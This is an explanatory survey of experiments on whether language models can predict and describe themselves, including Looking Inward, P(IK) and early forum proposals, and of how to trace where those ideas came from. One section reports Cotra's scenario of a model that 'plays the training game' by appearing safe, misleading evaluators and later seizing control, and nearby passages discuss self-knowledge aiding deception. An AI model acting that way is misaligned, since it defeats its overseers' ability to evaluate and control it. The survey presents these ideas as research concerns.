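# Experiments on self-prediction and learned self-description in language models, and where their ideas came from

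## The questions the experiments ask, and how a paper's ancestry can be traced

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. It learns to do this from a very large body of text, some of it about language models. Since about 2022, researchers have tried to find out what such a model can correctly report about itself. Two kinds of experiment let them test this.

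### Two questions about self-knowledge

Suppose a researcher gives a model the sequence 1, 4, 6 and asks for the next number. In a separate conversation, she describes the same request and asks whether the model's next number would be odd or even. The model's response to the actual request is its object-level behaviour. Its answer to the odd-or-even question is a self-prediction, which is correct if it matches that behaviour. If the model continues the sequence with 2, the correct self-prediction is "even", whether or not 2 is a sensible continuation. Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, used questions like this one to test whether a model predicts itself better than another model can.

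The other kind of experiment begins with fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Fine-tuning changes the model's internal parameters, so the new behaviour persists without the examples in the prompt. For instance, every example might offer £50 for certain or a one-in-ten chance of £500, with the gamble always recorded as the answer. Both options are worth the same on average, so always choosing the gamble shows a taste for risk, though no example mentions risk. The researchers then ask the model to describe how it makes decisions. Long, who co-wrote *Looking Inward*, includes an experiment of this type in the reading list *Internal experience machines* (2026). In that experiment, models described the risk-seeking policy with no examples of their own choices in the prompt.

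A correct description of that kind may come from out-of-context reasoning, which means drawing a conclusion from facts spread over the training data when none of those facts is in the prompt. For example, if one training document names a woman's employer and another gives the city of the employer's only office, a model that can later name the city where she works, with neither document in its prompt, has reasoned out of context. Binder and colleagues distinguish this from introspection, which they say yields facts that the training data alone do not logically or probabilistically imply. "I tend to gamble" follows from a thousand examples of gambling. It is notable that a model can say so after fine-tuning on them, but it may have inferred this from the training data without examining its own internal states.

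Researchers have studied calibration for longer. Calibration is the agreement between stated or predicted probabilities and actual frequencies. A forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain on a hundred days is well calibrated if it rains on about seventy of them. According to Long, some of the earliest research on self-knowledge in language models was about whether a model's confidence in an answer tracks its chance of being right. Calibration also applies to self-prediction. In an example from Binder and colleagues, a model that is asked many times to name an animal outputs "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%. The second letter of both "cat" and "bat" is "a", so a perfectly calibrated model, when asked for the second letter of its answer, would predict "a" 70% of the time.

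Situational awareness is a model's knowledge of what it is and of its circumstances, such as whether it is being trained, tested or used by the public. It is broader than introspection because much of this knowledge can come from outside the model, for example from a statement in the prompt that the conversation is a test.

Self-knowledge would be special if it involved privileged access, a way of knowing facts about oneself that an outside observer with the same behavioural data lacks. Binder and colleagues give the example of Alice, who sits in class thinking about her unwell grandmother. Her classmates may notice that she is distracted, and a close friend may guess the reason, but Alice does not have to work it out from clues. The comparison with a language model is loose, because Alice reports a thought she is having now, while the model in the odd-or-even case reports what it would do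 in a hypothetical situation. Long notes that some researchers prefer "self-modeling" or "self-knowledge" for facts about behaviour and reserve "introspection" for access to internal states, and he sees no consensus yet on a definition.

Introspection is hard to test because a model can make a true statement about itself without any such access. "I am GPT-4o from OpenAI" is true when GPT-4o outputs it, but OpenAI probably put that sentence, or a similar one, in the fine-tuning data or the prompt. The model may be repeating it as it would repeat the capital of France. Binder and colleagues wrote their definition of introspection to exclude such cases. Under their definition, a fact counts as introspective for a model M1 if M1 reports it correctly when asked and a stronger model M2, given M1's training data and the same question, does not report it. Whether a statement is introspective can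 therefore depend on what the model was trained on. "I am bad at 3-digit multiplication" might be introspective, but if the training data contained many corrections of failed multiplications, another model could draw the same conclusion from them.

The definition excludes certain sources of knowledge but leaves open how M1 arrives at its answer. How well it works in practice therefore depends on how good an observer M2 is. If M2 were weak or poorly trained, M1 would look introspective when it merely had better information.

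### Forum posts and papers

Some of the people who run these experiments also belong to a community that discusses artificial intelligence on two websites, LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum. LessWrong is a public site with a long-standing focus on reasoning and the risks of advanced AI. The Alignment Forum is a narrower site for technical research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend, and everything on it also appears on LessWrong. The EA Forum's reference entry *AI Alignment Forum* dates the site's official launch to 29 October 2018 and names a predecessor, the Agent Foundations Forum, from around 2015.

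Forum posts differ from journal articles most obviously in their review process. A guide on the site, *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?*, puts the number of members who can post directly to the AI Alignment Forum at about 50 to 100. Other people's work goes through a queue. Under the forum's submission rules, a non-member's post appears on LessWrong at once, and a decision on whether to accept it for the Alignment Forum follows within three days. This review checks whether a post belongs on the forum, and is much lighter than peer review, in which specialists examine methods and claims before publication. Readers may or may not add serious criticism in the comments afterwards.

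The contrast is smaller with arXiv, the online archive where most research on language models first appears. Its moderators screen submissions for type and basic quality, and they have turned away at least one technically solid forum post as a "blog post", but they do not referee. A paper's presence on arXiv is therefore not a mark of academic vetting that a forum post lacks. *An Alignment Journal*, a proposal for a new peer-reviewed journal, groups preprints, technical reports from laboratories and forum posts together as informally reviewed research. Such work is distributed very quickly, and a few pieces attract deep scrutiny, but most receive little expert attention. An earlier announcement of the same project, also titled *An Alignment Journal*, calls peer review in alignment research "particularly fragmented".

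The date on a forum post shows when it first went up, but its author can edit the text later, so an archived copy is better evidence of what readers could have seen in a given month. arXiv keeps each version of a paper with its date, which makes changes easier to follow.

A forum writer usually credits earlier work with a link in the sentence and may assume that regular readers know the background, while a paper has a formal reference list that citation databases can count. Forum users have remarked that a machine-learning paper gains more credibility from citing an arXiv paper than from citing a post. An author who could cite either therefore has a reason to choose the paper.

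The researchers who post on the Alignment Forum overlap with those who publish papers. The guide for newcomers described the forum's members as researchers at DeepMind, OpenAI and several university and independent institutes, together with their collaborators. *Looking Inward* has authors from UC San Diego, New York University and the AI company Anthropic, among other places. Owain Evans, who supervised the paper, had co-written an Alignment Forum post in 2022. Some arXiv papers began as posts, and laboratories also put their research on arXiv, often with an accompanying blog post.

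Work on AI safety is scattered across venues and media, which makes it hard to survey the field or trace where an idea came from. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, compared research on AI safety with research on AI ethics. For ethics, they used the complete proceedings of two conferences. AI safety has no peer-reviewed conference devoted only to it, so they extended an existing collection of peer-reviewed papers with work from 35 laboratories and individual researchers, including preprints. *Researching Alignment Research* (2022), an earlier survey, attributes the spread of alignment work across different media to a wish to exchange ideas quickly, and warns that the result is opaque to newcomers.

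### Four relations between an earlier text and a later paper

If a forum post from 2021 and a paper from 2024 contain similar ideas about self-knowledge, the paper may cite the post, the post may have influenced the paper through other papers or through people its authors know, or the two may be unrelated.

Direct citation is the easiest relation to establish, since the earlier text is in the reference list. It shows that at least one author knew of the text by the time the paper was finished. It doesn't show that the idea came from there, because authors cite for several reasons. *Hidden Citations Obscure True Impact in Science* (Meng, Varol and Barabási, 2023) lists signalling prior knowledge, gaining credibility and guarding against charges of plagiarism. The sentence around the citation usually makes its purpose clear. For example, *Looking Inward* cites the 2022 forum post by Evans and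 his co-authors, which reports how new models scored on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat popular falsehoods. The citation shows contact with the forum, but it doesn't show where the idea of self-prediction came from.

In indirect descent, a paper cites an intermediate work that cites the earlier text. Reference lists can show this chain, but to show descent, the intermediate work must also carry the relevant idea, and the later authors must have used that part of it. Two-step chains are common where influence is real. Meng and colleagues examined physics papers that name a well-known discovery without citing the paper that introduced it. In three of the four topics they traced in detail, about 60% of these papers cited another work that did cite the original. For references drawn at random from the whole of arXiv, the share was negligible. It will be higher in a small, young field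 where most authors cite the same dozen papers, because two-step chains will connect many pairs of texts that have no particular relation. In such a field, the evidence for descent must come mostly from the content of the intermediate work.

Ideas also spread through conversation, when authors who share an office, a fellowship or a former collaborator exchange suggestions that they never cite. Evidence of such contact comes from lists of co-authors, acknowledgements, statements of who did what, and authors' later recollections. A statement of contributions can be especially useful because it narrows the search. The one in *Looking Inward* credits Evans with the original idea and framing, so what he had read and written beforehand matters more than what a colleague who joined to run evaluations had read. A shared collaborator shows only that an idea could have been passed on, and confirming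 that it was requires an author's own account, which faulty memory or a wish for credit can distort.

Independent discovery is common enough in science that the sociologist Robert K. Merton named such cases "multiples". The usual example is Newton and Leibniz's separate formulations of calculus. Some multiples are nearly simultaneous, while in others a researcher unknowingly repeats a discovery made years before. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that researchers in neighbouring parts of AI may "rediscover" one another's concepts without citing them. They did not count cases of rediscovery, but the conditions for it are present. Using a language model as the judge, they classed 95.4% of the safety and ethics papers as not engaging with the other field. That figure may not apply to the boundary between forum writing and academic machine learning, which has more people on both sides of it.

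Independence is hard to prove because it requires showing that earlier work had no influence. The best available evidence is an account of how the idea came from somewhere else. Dated notes or drafts can supply one, and so can a different literature that leads naturally to the same experiment. For self-prediction, calibration research is an obvious candidate, because a researcher who has asked a model how likely its answer is to be correct could easily go on to ask whether its answer will be an even number.

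### What citations and dates leave open

A missing citation is weak evidence that an author did not know a text. Merton described one reason, which he called "obliteration by incorporation", in which an idea becomes so familiar that people use it without naming its source. Physicists who write about general relativity, for example, rarely cite Einstein's 1915 paper. To measure how often this happens, Meng and colleagues used software to find phrases that refer unambiguously to one discovery, then looked for papers that used such a phrase without citing the source. Across 343 topics in physics, foundational papers received on average about as many of these hidden citations as explicit ones (0.98 to 1). For the 1981 paper that introduced cosmological inflation, hidden citations outnumbered explicit ones by 8.8 to 1, although the researchers regard their figures for individual papers as provisional.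 Papers were less likely to cite the source when their topic was mentioned more often in the literature.

These results do not carry over directly to research on self-knowledge in AI. Physics topics have had decades to become common knowledge, whereas the texts considered here are mostly a few years apart. The method also depends on phrases that are specific to a single source. "Situational awareness" was an ordinary term in aviation and military psychology long before it was applied to language models, so its appearance in a paper does not show that the paper drew on a particular forum post. A shared label also does not identify who originated an idea. In the physics study, the titles and abstracts of 78.8% of the 880 foundational papers did not contain the phrase by which the discovery became known, which suggests that other people usually named it.

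An author may also omit a source because a journal limits the number of references, or because a review article seems more convenient to cite. Sometimes the author has never seen the source. Readers can't tell from the reference list why a source is missing.

An earlier publication date also does not establish that a text influenced a later one. It can only rule out influence in the reverse direction, since a post from 2021 cannot owe anything to a paper from 2024 (later edits aside). Authors start work well before they publish, so a post that appeared two months before a paper may have come too late to affect the design of its experiments, even if the authors read and cited it. A stronger case needs some evidence that the authors had access to the earlier text while they were planning the work, and a resemblance too specific to have come from common background. A shared interest in whether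 a model knows itself is very weak evidence. The resemblance would need explaining if both texts proposed training a second model on the first model's answers and comparing the two models' predictions of the first model's behavior.

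## What had been written before the experiments, on forums and in papers

Psychologists were comparing people's accounts of themselves with outsiders' guesses decades before anyone tried the same with language models. Most of the important texts applying the idea to language models appeared between May 2022 and November 2023, some on forums and others in academic or laboratory papers.

### Doubts about human self-report

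In 1977, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson published *Telling more than we can know*, which reviewed experiments on whether people can report the causes of their own behaviour. In one experiment, shoppers judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings, arranged in a row, was the best. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, yet none gave position as a reason, and nearly all denied its influence when the researchers suggested it.

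In other studies, people who had only a description of the situation named much the same causes as the participants did. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that participants had no direct view of the process and were applying common beliefs about what affects a choice, as any outsider could. Comparing participants with outsiders comes close to a test for privileged access, and *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Hu and Mahowald, 2025) cites the article. Nisbett and Wilson's conclusion was only about causes, however, and they accepted that people know some private facts, such as what they are paying attention to or what they plan to do.

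In *The Unreliability of Naive Introspection* (2008), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argued that people make large mistakes even about their current conscious experience. For instance, many wrongly believe that they see a wide area in front of them sharply. If they stare straight ahead and slowly bring a playing card in from the side, they usually can't name the card until it is close to the centre of their gaze.

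Self-reports can still have value despite these findings. In *Towards Evaluating AI Systems for Moral Status Using Self-Reports*, Perez and Long (2023) cite a survey of consciousness scientists in which the four most popular measures of conscious perception all involved self-report. Perez and Long expect that reports from AI systems could likewise become informative without being infallible.

In 2023, the philosophers François Kammerer and Keith Frankish asked what forms introspection might take in beings unlike humans, and other writers responded with articles on animals, groups and AI. Their minimal definition, as quoted in *Internal experience machines*, requires that a system represent its own current mental states and be able to use that information to control its behaviour as it acts. The definition in *Looking Inward* instead depends on what a second model could learn from the training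 data. A model that monitored its own uncertainty and used it to decide whether to answer would probably count as introspective for Kammerer and Frankish, even if an outside observer could estimate that uncertainty equally well.

The idea that a machine might know itself better than its makers do also predates language models. Perez and Long point to a 1994 article by the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who was then involved in a robotics project. Dennett speculated that if the robot learned to hold a proper conversation, it would rival the people monitoring it as a source of knowledge about what it was doing and why.

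By 2022, psychologists had begun to give language models tests designed for people. In *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3*, Marcel Binz and Eric Schulz gave OpenAI's language model GPT-3 standard problems from decision research. It did as well as people or better on some of them, but small changes to a problem could cause it to make large errors. In 2023, Thilo Hagendorff proposed the name "machine psychology" for this kind of work. The work helped establish the practice of treating a model as an experimental participant, but it is of little help in studying a model's self-knowledge. A model may have read both the test and the usual human answers, and its answers to a questionnaire about its habits mean little until somebody checks them against its actual behavior.

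### From calibration to self-knowledge

Machine-learning researchers approached the subject through calibration, and at first they mostly studied the probabilities that a model assigns to its possible outputs. In *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words* (May 2022), Lin, Hilton and Evans explain that these probabilities apply to particular wordings. If a model could express the same claim in twenty ways, each version might have a low probability even when the claim is almost certainly true. They fine-tuned GPT-3 to state its confidence in words or numbers after each answer.

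Their training set contained about 10,000 addition and subtraction problems, each with GPT-3's own answer and a confidence label, which was GPT-3's success rate on problems of that type. If it got 19% of one kind of rounding problem right, every example of that kind was labeled "19%", including the ones it had answered correctly. The researchers then tested the model on unfamiliar problems, some with several correct answers, such as naming any prime number below 208, and others involving multiplication and division.

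The score for each stated confidence was its squared distance from the outcome, so lower is better. On the problems with several correct answers, the fine-tuned model scored 22.0, against 34.1 for a baseline that always gave the same confidence. On multiplication and division it did no better than the baseline, scoring 15.5 against 15.3. It was also underconfident on the problems with several answers, which were much easier for GPT-3 than the training problems.

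To check whether GPT-3 had merely learned what makes arithmetic hard, Lin and colleagues trained a simple statistical model to predict GPT-3's success from the number of digits, the operation and the number format. GPT-3 did clearly better than this model on multiplication and division (12.7 against 17.7, where lower is better) but hardly better on problems with several answers (29.0 against 29.7). GPT-3 also became almost as well calibrated from 50 examples in its prompt as from fine-tuning, which they took as tentative evidence that it already had some internal representation of its uncertainty. They did not test whether a second language model could forecast GPT-3's accuracy, so general knowledge of which sums are difficult for such models could still explain much of the result.

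Two months later, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic published a larger study, *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022). They treated self-knowledge as one part of honesty and described it as including accurate predictions by AI systems "about their own behavior and reasoning". But they tested one kind of prediction, whether the model would answer a question correctly.

They called the predicted probability P(IK), for "I know". To train a model to produce it, they had the model answer each question 30 times, with some randomness. If 20 answers were right and 10 wrong, the training set included 20 copies of the question marked "I know" and 10 marked "I don't know". They then fine-tuned the model, with a small extra component attached, to output a probability after reading the question and before answering it. They also tried having the model state a percentage in words,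 but saw no major gains in early experiments.

P(IK) does not always measure knowledge. In an example that Kadavath and colleagues credit to Owain Evans, a model has to name a composite number between 1 and 100. A model that picked numbers at random would be right about three times in four, so an accurate P(IK) would be about 75% even if the model did not know what a composite number was.

After training on trivia questions alone, their largest model, which had 52 billion parameters, could usually separate new trivia questions it would get right from ones it would get wrong. The standard measure of this is the chance that a question the model answers correctly receives a higher P(IK) than one it answers incorrectly, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. The model scored 0.864 on trivia and 0.928 on arithmetic, but only 0.606 on supplying the missing last word of a passage. P(IK) also rose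 when the prompt contained relevant information. For a question asking which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, it rose from 18% to 78% when the researchers put an encyclopedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question.

However, a model could do well on all these tests by judging how hard a question is in general. An obscure question about rodeo is hard for almost every model but becomes easy when the article is provided. Kadavath and colleagues raise this objection and try to address it in section 5.5 by comparing two models.

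### The proposal that Kokotajlo wrote in July 2022

Daniel Kokotajlo, then a researcher at OpenAI, was working on the same objection. In July 2022 he wrote a document on how to define and measure self-awareness in language models. He later got approval to post a lightly edited version on LessWrong, apparently in February 2024. Until then it was unpublished, though colleagues may have seen it.

Kokotajlo divided self-awareness into self-knowledge, introspection and self-location. Self-knowledge is how much a model knows about the system that bears its name, including its design, its training and the people in charge of it. He suggested measuring this with a large exam whose questions require understanding, because a model could otherwise pass by memorising a list of phrases about itself.

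Kokotajlo uses "introspection" to mean that a model knows some facts about itself directly, rather than inferring them all from training data or observation. His examples include whether it knows the answer to a question, what it is planning, how it would react in a given situation, and what its "mesa-objective" is. That term comes from the forums and refers to a goal that a model acquires during training, which may differ from the one its developers intended.

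Self-location is less familiar. A model locates itself if it acts on facts about the system with its name, rather than merely storing them. Kokotajlo imagines a company that, on request, replaces people's personal details with "redacted for privacy" in its next model's training text. The model learns of this policy from an interview with an engineer, and learns from a web forum that a certain man has made the request. Later in training, it has to continue a sentence in which the man says where he lives. If it predicts "redacted for privacy", it has connected a fact about "the company's new model" to its own task.

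He invented three systems to show that a system can have some of these abilities without the others. OracleBot has read a great deal about itself and can predict what an inspection of its internal workings would reveal, but does not know that it is OracleBot. HelperBot, which does short office tasks, knows what it is and acts accordingly, but cannot introspect. GamerFriend can introspect and locate itself, but knows very little about neural networks or the company that made it, because its developers removed such facts from its training data.

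Kokotajlo proposed testing introspection by asking a model about itself and comparing its accuracy with its own accuracy on similar questions about other models, and with other models' accuracy on the same questions about it. He illustrated this with two fictional models, BigBot and OmegaStar, which are similar in size and design and were trained on nearly the same text. Both take a knowledge test and, for each question, estimate how likely each model is to answer correctly. BigBot gets 56% of the test right and OmegaStar 57%. Kokotajlo invented the following accuracies for their forecasts.

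| Forecaster | Forecasts about BigBot | Forecasts about OmegaStar |
|---|---|---|
| BigBot | 95% | 90% |
| OmegaStar | 90% | 90% |

BigBot scores 95% when predicting itself, five points higher than when predicting OmegaStar, so general forecasting skill alone doesn't explain its score. OmegaStar scores only 90% when predicting BigBot, so the explanation isn't simply that BigBot is easy to predict. Since the two models were trained on almost the same text, that text is unlikely to have given BigBot much more information about itself than it gave OmegaStar. Kokotajlo concluded that BigBot has some form of introspection, and that OmegaStar may or may not have it.

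The figures support a slightly weaker conclusion. If effects on accuracy simply add up, Kokotajlo's table shows that at least one of the models has an advantage in forecasting itself, but not which one. For example, BigBot could be five points better at forecasting any model and five points easier to forecast, while only OmegaStar has a special advantage in forecasting itself, also worth five points. Starting from 85%, this gives 95% for BigBot on itself and 90% for the other three combinations, as in the table. Forecasts by additional models would help because they would show whether BigBot is easier to predict.

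### The same comparison with real models

Kokotajlo added a note to the document saying that Kadavath and colleagues had published a very similar experiment the day after he wrote this passage. The first version of their paper is dated 11 July 2022, so he would have written the passage on about 10 July. His note is the only evidence for this order of events. The Anthropic team must have designed and run its experiment well before 11 July, so it can't have come from a passage written the day before. If his account is right, he had not seen their paper either. This looks like a small case of independent discovery, although both sides may have drawn on earlier conversations, since many researchers in the field knew one another.

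The Anthropic researchers used two 12-billion-parameter models of the same design, called A and B. One had trained on four repetitions of a high-quality collection of text, the other on a single copy mixed with a larger amount of lower-quality web text. They trained each model to predict its own success on trivia questions. The two models mostly got the same questions right and wrong, so the informative cases were the 650 test questions that only A answered correctly and the 826 that only B did.

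On the questions that only A got right, A's average P(IK) was 0.463 and B's was 0.409. On those that only B got right, A's average was 0.408 and B's was 0.477. Each model was more confident about the questions that it alone got right. If P(IK) reflected only general difficulty, both models should have had lower averages on the same group of questions. But the differences are small. A's two averages are only 0.055 apart, so its prediction for any one of these questions was of little use.

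This experiment also leaves open where the model-specific information came from. Model A was trained on a record of A's successes, and model B on a record of B's. If A was strong on sport and weak on opera, it would have learned that from the record, as would any other model trained on it. To test whether the information came from the records or from the models themselves, the researchers trained both models on both records. The table gives the results on the same scale as before, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

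| Model that makes the predictions | Trained and tested on A's record | Trained and tested on B's record |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8633 | 0.8460 |
| B | 0.8631 | 0.8717 |

Model B predicted its own successes better than Model A predicted them, by about 0.026. The two models predicted A's successes almost equally well. Kadavath and colleagues called these results "mixed but encouraging". They saw much the same pattern on just the questions where the models differed.

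Kokotajlo began to question his method because it seemed implausible to him that one of two such similar models would learn to introspect while the other did not. He suspected a fault in the data or the training, or some other process that happened to be easier for B. A simpler possibility is that B was slightly better at learning to predict any model, and that both models had the same small advantage, about 0.013, in predicting themselves. That would produce scores much like those in his table, because B's general skill would cancel out A's advantage on A's record. The differences are small and the table has no margins of error, so chance could also explain part of the pattern.

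### Why forum writers worried about models that understand their training

On the forums, interest in self-knowledge came largely from concern about deception. The best-known statement of that concern, Ajeya Cotra's *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*, also appeared in July 2022. It describes an imaginary company, Magma, that trains a model called Alex on a wide range of difficult tasks. Human evaluators and automatic measures score Alex's work, and training strengthens whatever behaviour earns high scores.

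In Cotra's story, Alex comes to understand that it is a machine-learning model, how Magma designed and trained it, and how the people who score it tend to think. She calls this understanding "situational awareness". Because evaluators make systematic mistakes, some dishonest answers score higher than honest ones. Alex understands its position and is trained to score highly, so it learns to appear safe at all times and to mislead people when that raises its score. Cotra calls this "playing the training game". She thinks the same tendencies would probably lead Alex to seize control once copies of it work in the outside world, where humans can no longer follow what they do.

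Cotra presents this as the likely outcome if companies race to build the most powerful models they can, this kind of training is enough to produce a model that can transform science, and companies take only basic safety measures. She doesn't claim that all three assumptions are true, and describes the scenario as simpler and faster than what she expects.

Her argument matters to the later experiments because it gives a reason to measure what models know about themselves. If Alex behaves well because it recognises a test, good test results are no evidence that it is safe. But Alex could learn most of what it knows about its situation by reading, so a model could have a great deal of situational awareness and still predict its own next answer no better than an outsider could.

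Kokotajlo connects the two subjects in an unfinished section of his document. He writes that to play the training game, a model needs to know its circumstances and have the self-location to act on that knowledge. He is less sure that it needs introspection, which he suggests might even hinder deception. His reason is that a model with no access to its real goals has less to hide, particularly if researchers can examine its internal workings.

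### Training on questions with known answers

Another line of forum writing began with consciousness. In August 2022, Ethan Perez, one of the Anthropic researchers behind P(IK), posted a short proposal on the Alignment Forum for testing whether language models are conscious. In November 2023, he and the philosopher Robert Long expanded it into a paper about any state that might give an AI system moral status, meaning that how the system is treated matters for its own sake. The main candidates are consciousness, pain and desire.

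Perez and Long consider current models' statements about their feelings worthless as evidence. A model may output "I am in pain" because its training data contains many similar sentences written by humans, or deny having feelings because its developers rewarded the denial. Perez and Long propose training models on questions about themselves whose answers researchers can check. If the models become accurate by drawing on their own internal states, that ability might carry over to questions researchers can't check.

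They cite Lin and colleagues as their inspiration, who had shown that such training works for confidence in arithmetic. Their own training questions are much broader. Some are about abilities, such as whether the model would do better with a calculator or internet access. Others are about internal processes, such as whether it looks for wheels when deciding if a picture shows a car. One question, "What would your response to question Q be?", is self-prediction in its simplest form.

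Researchers would need to test in stages whether the training carries over to new kinds of question. They would leave whole categories of question out of the training and see whether the model answers them correctly anyway. For example, they might train a model only on questions about its confidence and performance, then ask it which part of a text influenced its answer. If the model succeeded on categories quite unlike those in its training, Perez and Long would have some reason to trust its answers about desire or pain.

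The model could also learn to answer from outside evidence. To limit this, they suggest removing text about the model and its relatives from the training data, and preventing it from producing many answers and drawing conclusions from them. They also propose a comparison model that receives the same training in factual accuracy, but with questions about the world instead of itself. It has to answer "What is the average accuracy on SAT math questions?" instead of "What is your average accuracy on SAT math questions?". Both models are then asked whether they are conscious. If the model with self-knowledge training answered "yes" 30% of the time and the comparison model 20%, the ratio of 1.5 would indicate how far introspective evidence had shifted the answer.

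That inference depends on the two models differing only in their access to themselves. But the extra training might also make a model more willing to talk about itself, which could raise the ratio without any introspection. Perez and Long therefore recommend matching the two sets of questions closely and checking whether small changes in training alter the answers. They also note that training a model to introspect might create the states it then reports, since some theories hold that consciousness consists partly in representing one's own mental states.

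The last step of the proposal is the hardest to defend. Success on new checkable questions would show that a model can apply several concepts to itself, but pain may differ from all of those concepts in important ways. Testing on more held-out categories cannot settle this, because researchers can only score answers they can check. Perez and Long describe the approach as preliminary, and their paper reports no experiments.

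They also share some of Cotra's concern. A model that understands more about itself may find it easier to interfere with its training, so they would exclude questions about which dangerous behaviours the training fails to discourage. They would include the question about wheels and cars, because a model learns nothing from it that would help it deceive anyone.

### Which text came first with each idea

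Most of the components of *Looking Inward* were already in print when it appeared in October 2024. Among those earlier texts, the first to train a language model to report something about itself in words was a May 2022 paper by Lin and colleagues. They acknowledge that the writer Gwern Branwen had already elicited such reports in 2020, by showing that GPT-3 could express uncertainty about trivia when its prompt contained instructions and examples.

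The idea of having one model predict another's success also predates July 2022. Lin and colleagues describe 2020 work by Kamath, Jia and Liang, who trained a separate "calibrator" to predict whether a question-answering model would be right, so that the system could decline questions it would probably get wrong. The work did not compare the calibrator's predictions with the model's predictions about itself.

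Kadavath and colleagues published that comparison first. They also trained the outside model on the other model's record, whereas in Kokotajlo's example BigBot and OmegaStar answer questions about each other without such training. This difference matters for tracing where the idea came from, because a test of privileged access is fair only if the outside model is well informed. Anyone reading about self-knowledge in 2023 could have found the fair version in a well-known laboratory paper, while Kokotajlo's version was still unpublished.

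All of these comparisons concern whether an answer will be right. Kokotajlo's list of things a model might know by introspection is broader and includes how the model would react in a given situation. He therefore seems to have been the first to propose combining the prediction of behaviour with the comparison between models, although he worked out the numbers only for correct and incorrect answers. The public source for the prediction of behaviour was a different one, a May 2023 paper in which Angelica Chen and colleagues tested whether GPT-3 and GPT-4 models could predict what they would output in a different context. The models did poorly. Perez and Long credit that paper for the question about a model's own response, and added the suggestion of training models to answer it along with other questions about themselves.

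By the end of 2023, a researcher could have assembled the design of *Looking Inward* from published papers. One contained the question about the model's own response and the plan to train on it, and another contained the rival model trained on the same record. This doesn't show that anyone arrived at the design that way. It is also less clear than the dates suggest that the forums came first. Perez's August 2022 post came before the paper that grew out of it, but after the P(IK) study, which he co-authored.

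None of these texts contains an experiment on learned self-description, in which a model is trained on a behaviour and then has to describe it. Kokotajlo's most elaborate test of self-location comes nearest, but in it the model reads a description and has to produce the behaviour. He proposed adding a table to the training data that states how each of several models should complete certain prompts, and then checking whether each model completes them as the table specifies. His question about a model's acquired goals asks for a description of something learned, but he gave no way to check the answer, because nobody would know what the goals really were. Fine-tuning makes such a check possible, since a researcher who has trained a model to prefer gambles already knows what an accurate description would be.

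## Can a model predict itself better than another model can?

In October 2024, Binder and colleagues released *Looking Inward*, which tested whether a model can predict itself better than another model can. It used OpenAI's GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1. A revised paper appeared in 2025 at ICLR, a large machine-learning conference. All four models are well behind today's, so their failures are weak evidence about what current models can do.

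The paper's definition of introspection compares Llama with a stronger model that has Llama's training data. The researchers couldn't train GPT-4o on everything Meta had used for Llama, so they gave it thousands of examples of Llama's behaviour instead. They assumed that these would be roughly as useful as the training data for predicting Llama's behaviour.

### How the experiment works

The researchers first record what Llama does. For example, they ask it which country comes next in the list "Laos, Peru, Fiji". They set Llama to always produce its most probable output, so there is a single response to record, say "Togo". In a separate conversation, they ask Llama what the second letter of its response would be if it received the same request. The correct self-prediction is "o".

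The list of countries follows no rule, so different models tend to continue it differently. The design depends on this difference, because if the question were "What is one plus one?", GPT-4o could predict Llama's answer just by working out its own.

The researchers ask for a property of the response because Llama could give the whole response just by ignoring the opening words of the question and continuing the list. Other properties include the first word of the response, whether it begins with a vowel and, for questions about business decisions, whether it favours making money. Llama has to answer without writing out any reasoning, because if it could write "Togo" first, it would only have to read off the second letter.

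To teach a model this task, the researchers fine-tuned it on about 30,000 hypothetical questions with the correct answers. The questions came from six datasets, and the researchers kept six others for testing.

| Used for training | Kept for testing |
|---|---|
| Unfinished sentences from Wikipedia | Unfinished sentences from stories |
| Lists of countries | Lists of animals |
| Lists of colours | Lists of English words |
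| Choices about making money | Choices between short-term and long-term gain |
| Choices about gaining power | Choices between saving oneself and helping others |
| School science questions | Exam questions from many subjects |

The properties were the same in training and testing. For example, a model trained to give the second letter of a country was tested on giving the second letter of an animal. The test therefore shows whether the skill carries over to new subject matter, but not to new kinds of questions about the model itself.

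The researchers then trained the outside model, GPT-4o, to predict Llama. Fine-tuning had slightly changed Llama's behaviour, so they recorded it again and used the new recordings to train GPT-4o, matching the number and mix of examples Llama had trained on. This should have given GPT-4o a small advantage, because its examples came from the model it had to predict, while Llama had trained on its own earlier behaviour. Afterwards, they repeated the procedure with the roles reversed.

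### The main result

The table shows how often each model's predictions were correct on the six test datasets.

| Model that makes the predictions | Predicting Llama | Predicting GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | 48.5% | 36.6% |
| GPT-4o | 31.8% | 49.4% |

Each model predicted itself better than the other model did. If GPT-4o were merely better at predicting language models in general, it would have beaten Llama in both columns. If effects on accuracy add up, the four figures imply that a model gains almost 15 percentage points on average when it predicts itself. Kadavath and colleagues had found a much less clear pattern in their 2022 cross-prediction test. GPT-4 also had an advantage in predicting itself, but GPT-3.5's was only 0.8 points. Binder and colleagues suspect that GPT-3.5 was too weak to work out a response and one of its properties in a single step.

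Even the best models were wrong about half the time. In a 2025 interview with Daniel Filan, who hosts a podcast on AI risk research, Owain Evans said that near-ties make the task harder than it looks. Suppose a model continuing the sequence 7, 3, 2 gives the number 2 a probability of 41%, 1 a probability of 39% and 3 a probability of 20%. The recorded response is 2, so a self-prediction of "odd" would count as wrong. Yet "odd" would be a sensible prediction, because the model would produce an odd number 59% of the time if it chose according to these probabilities. Evans added that his team had stopped once the effect was clear and had not tried to maximize accuracy. He agreed with Filan's description of the results as "signs of life".

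GPT-4o might also have done badly at predicting Llama because it had too few examples. To check this, the researchers varied the number of examples from 1,000 to 30,000. GPT-4o's accuracy levelled off at 35.2% after about 10,000, somewhat higher than in the main comparison but still 13 points below Llama's accuracy in predicting itself. When GPT-4o predicted GPT-4, a model from the same company, its accuracy levelled off at about 36%, while GPT-4 scored 49.6% on itself.

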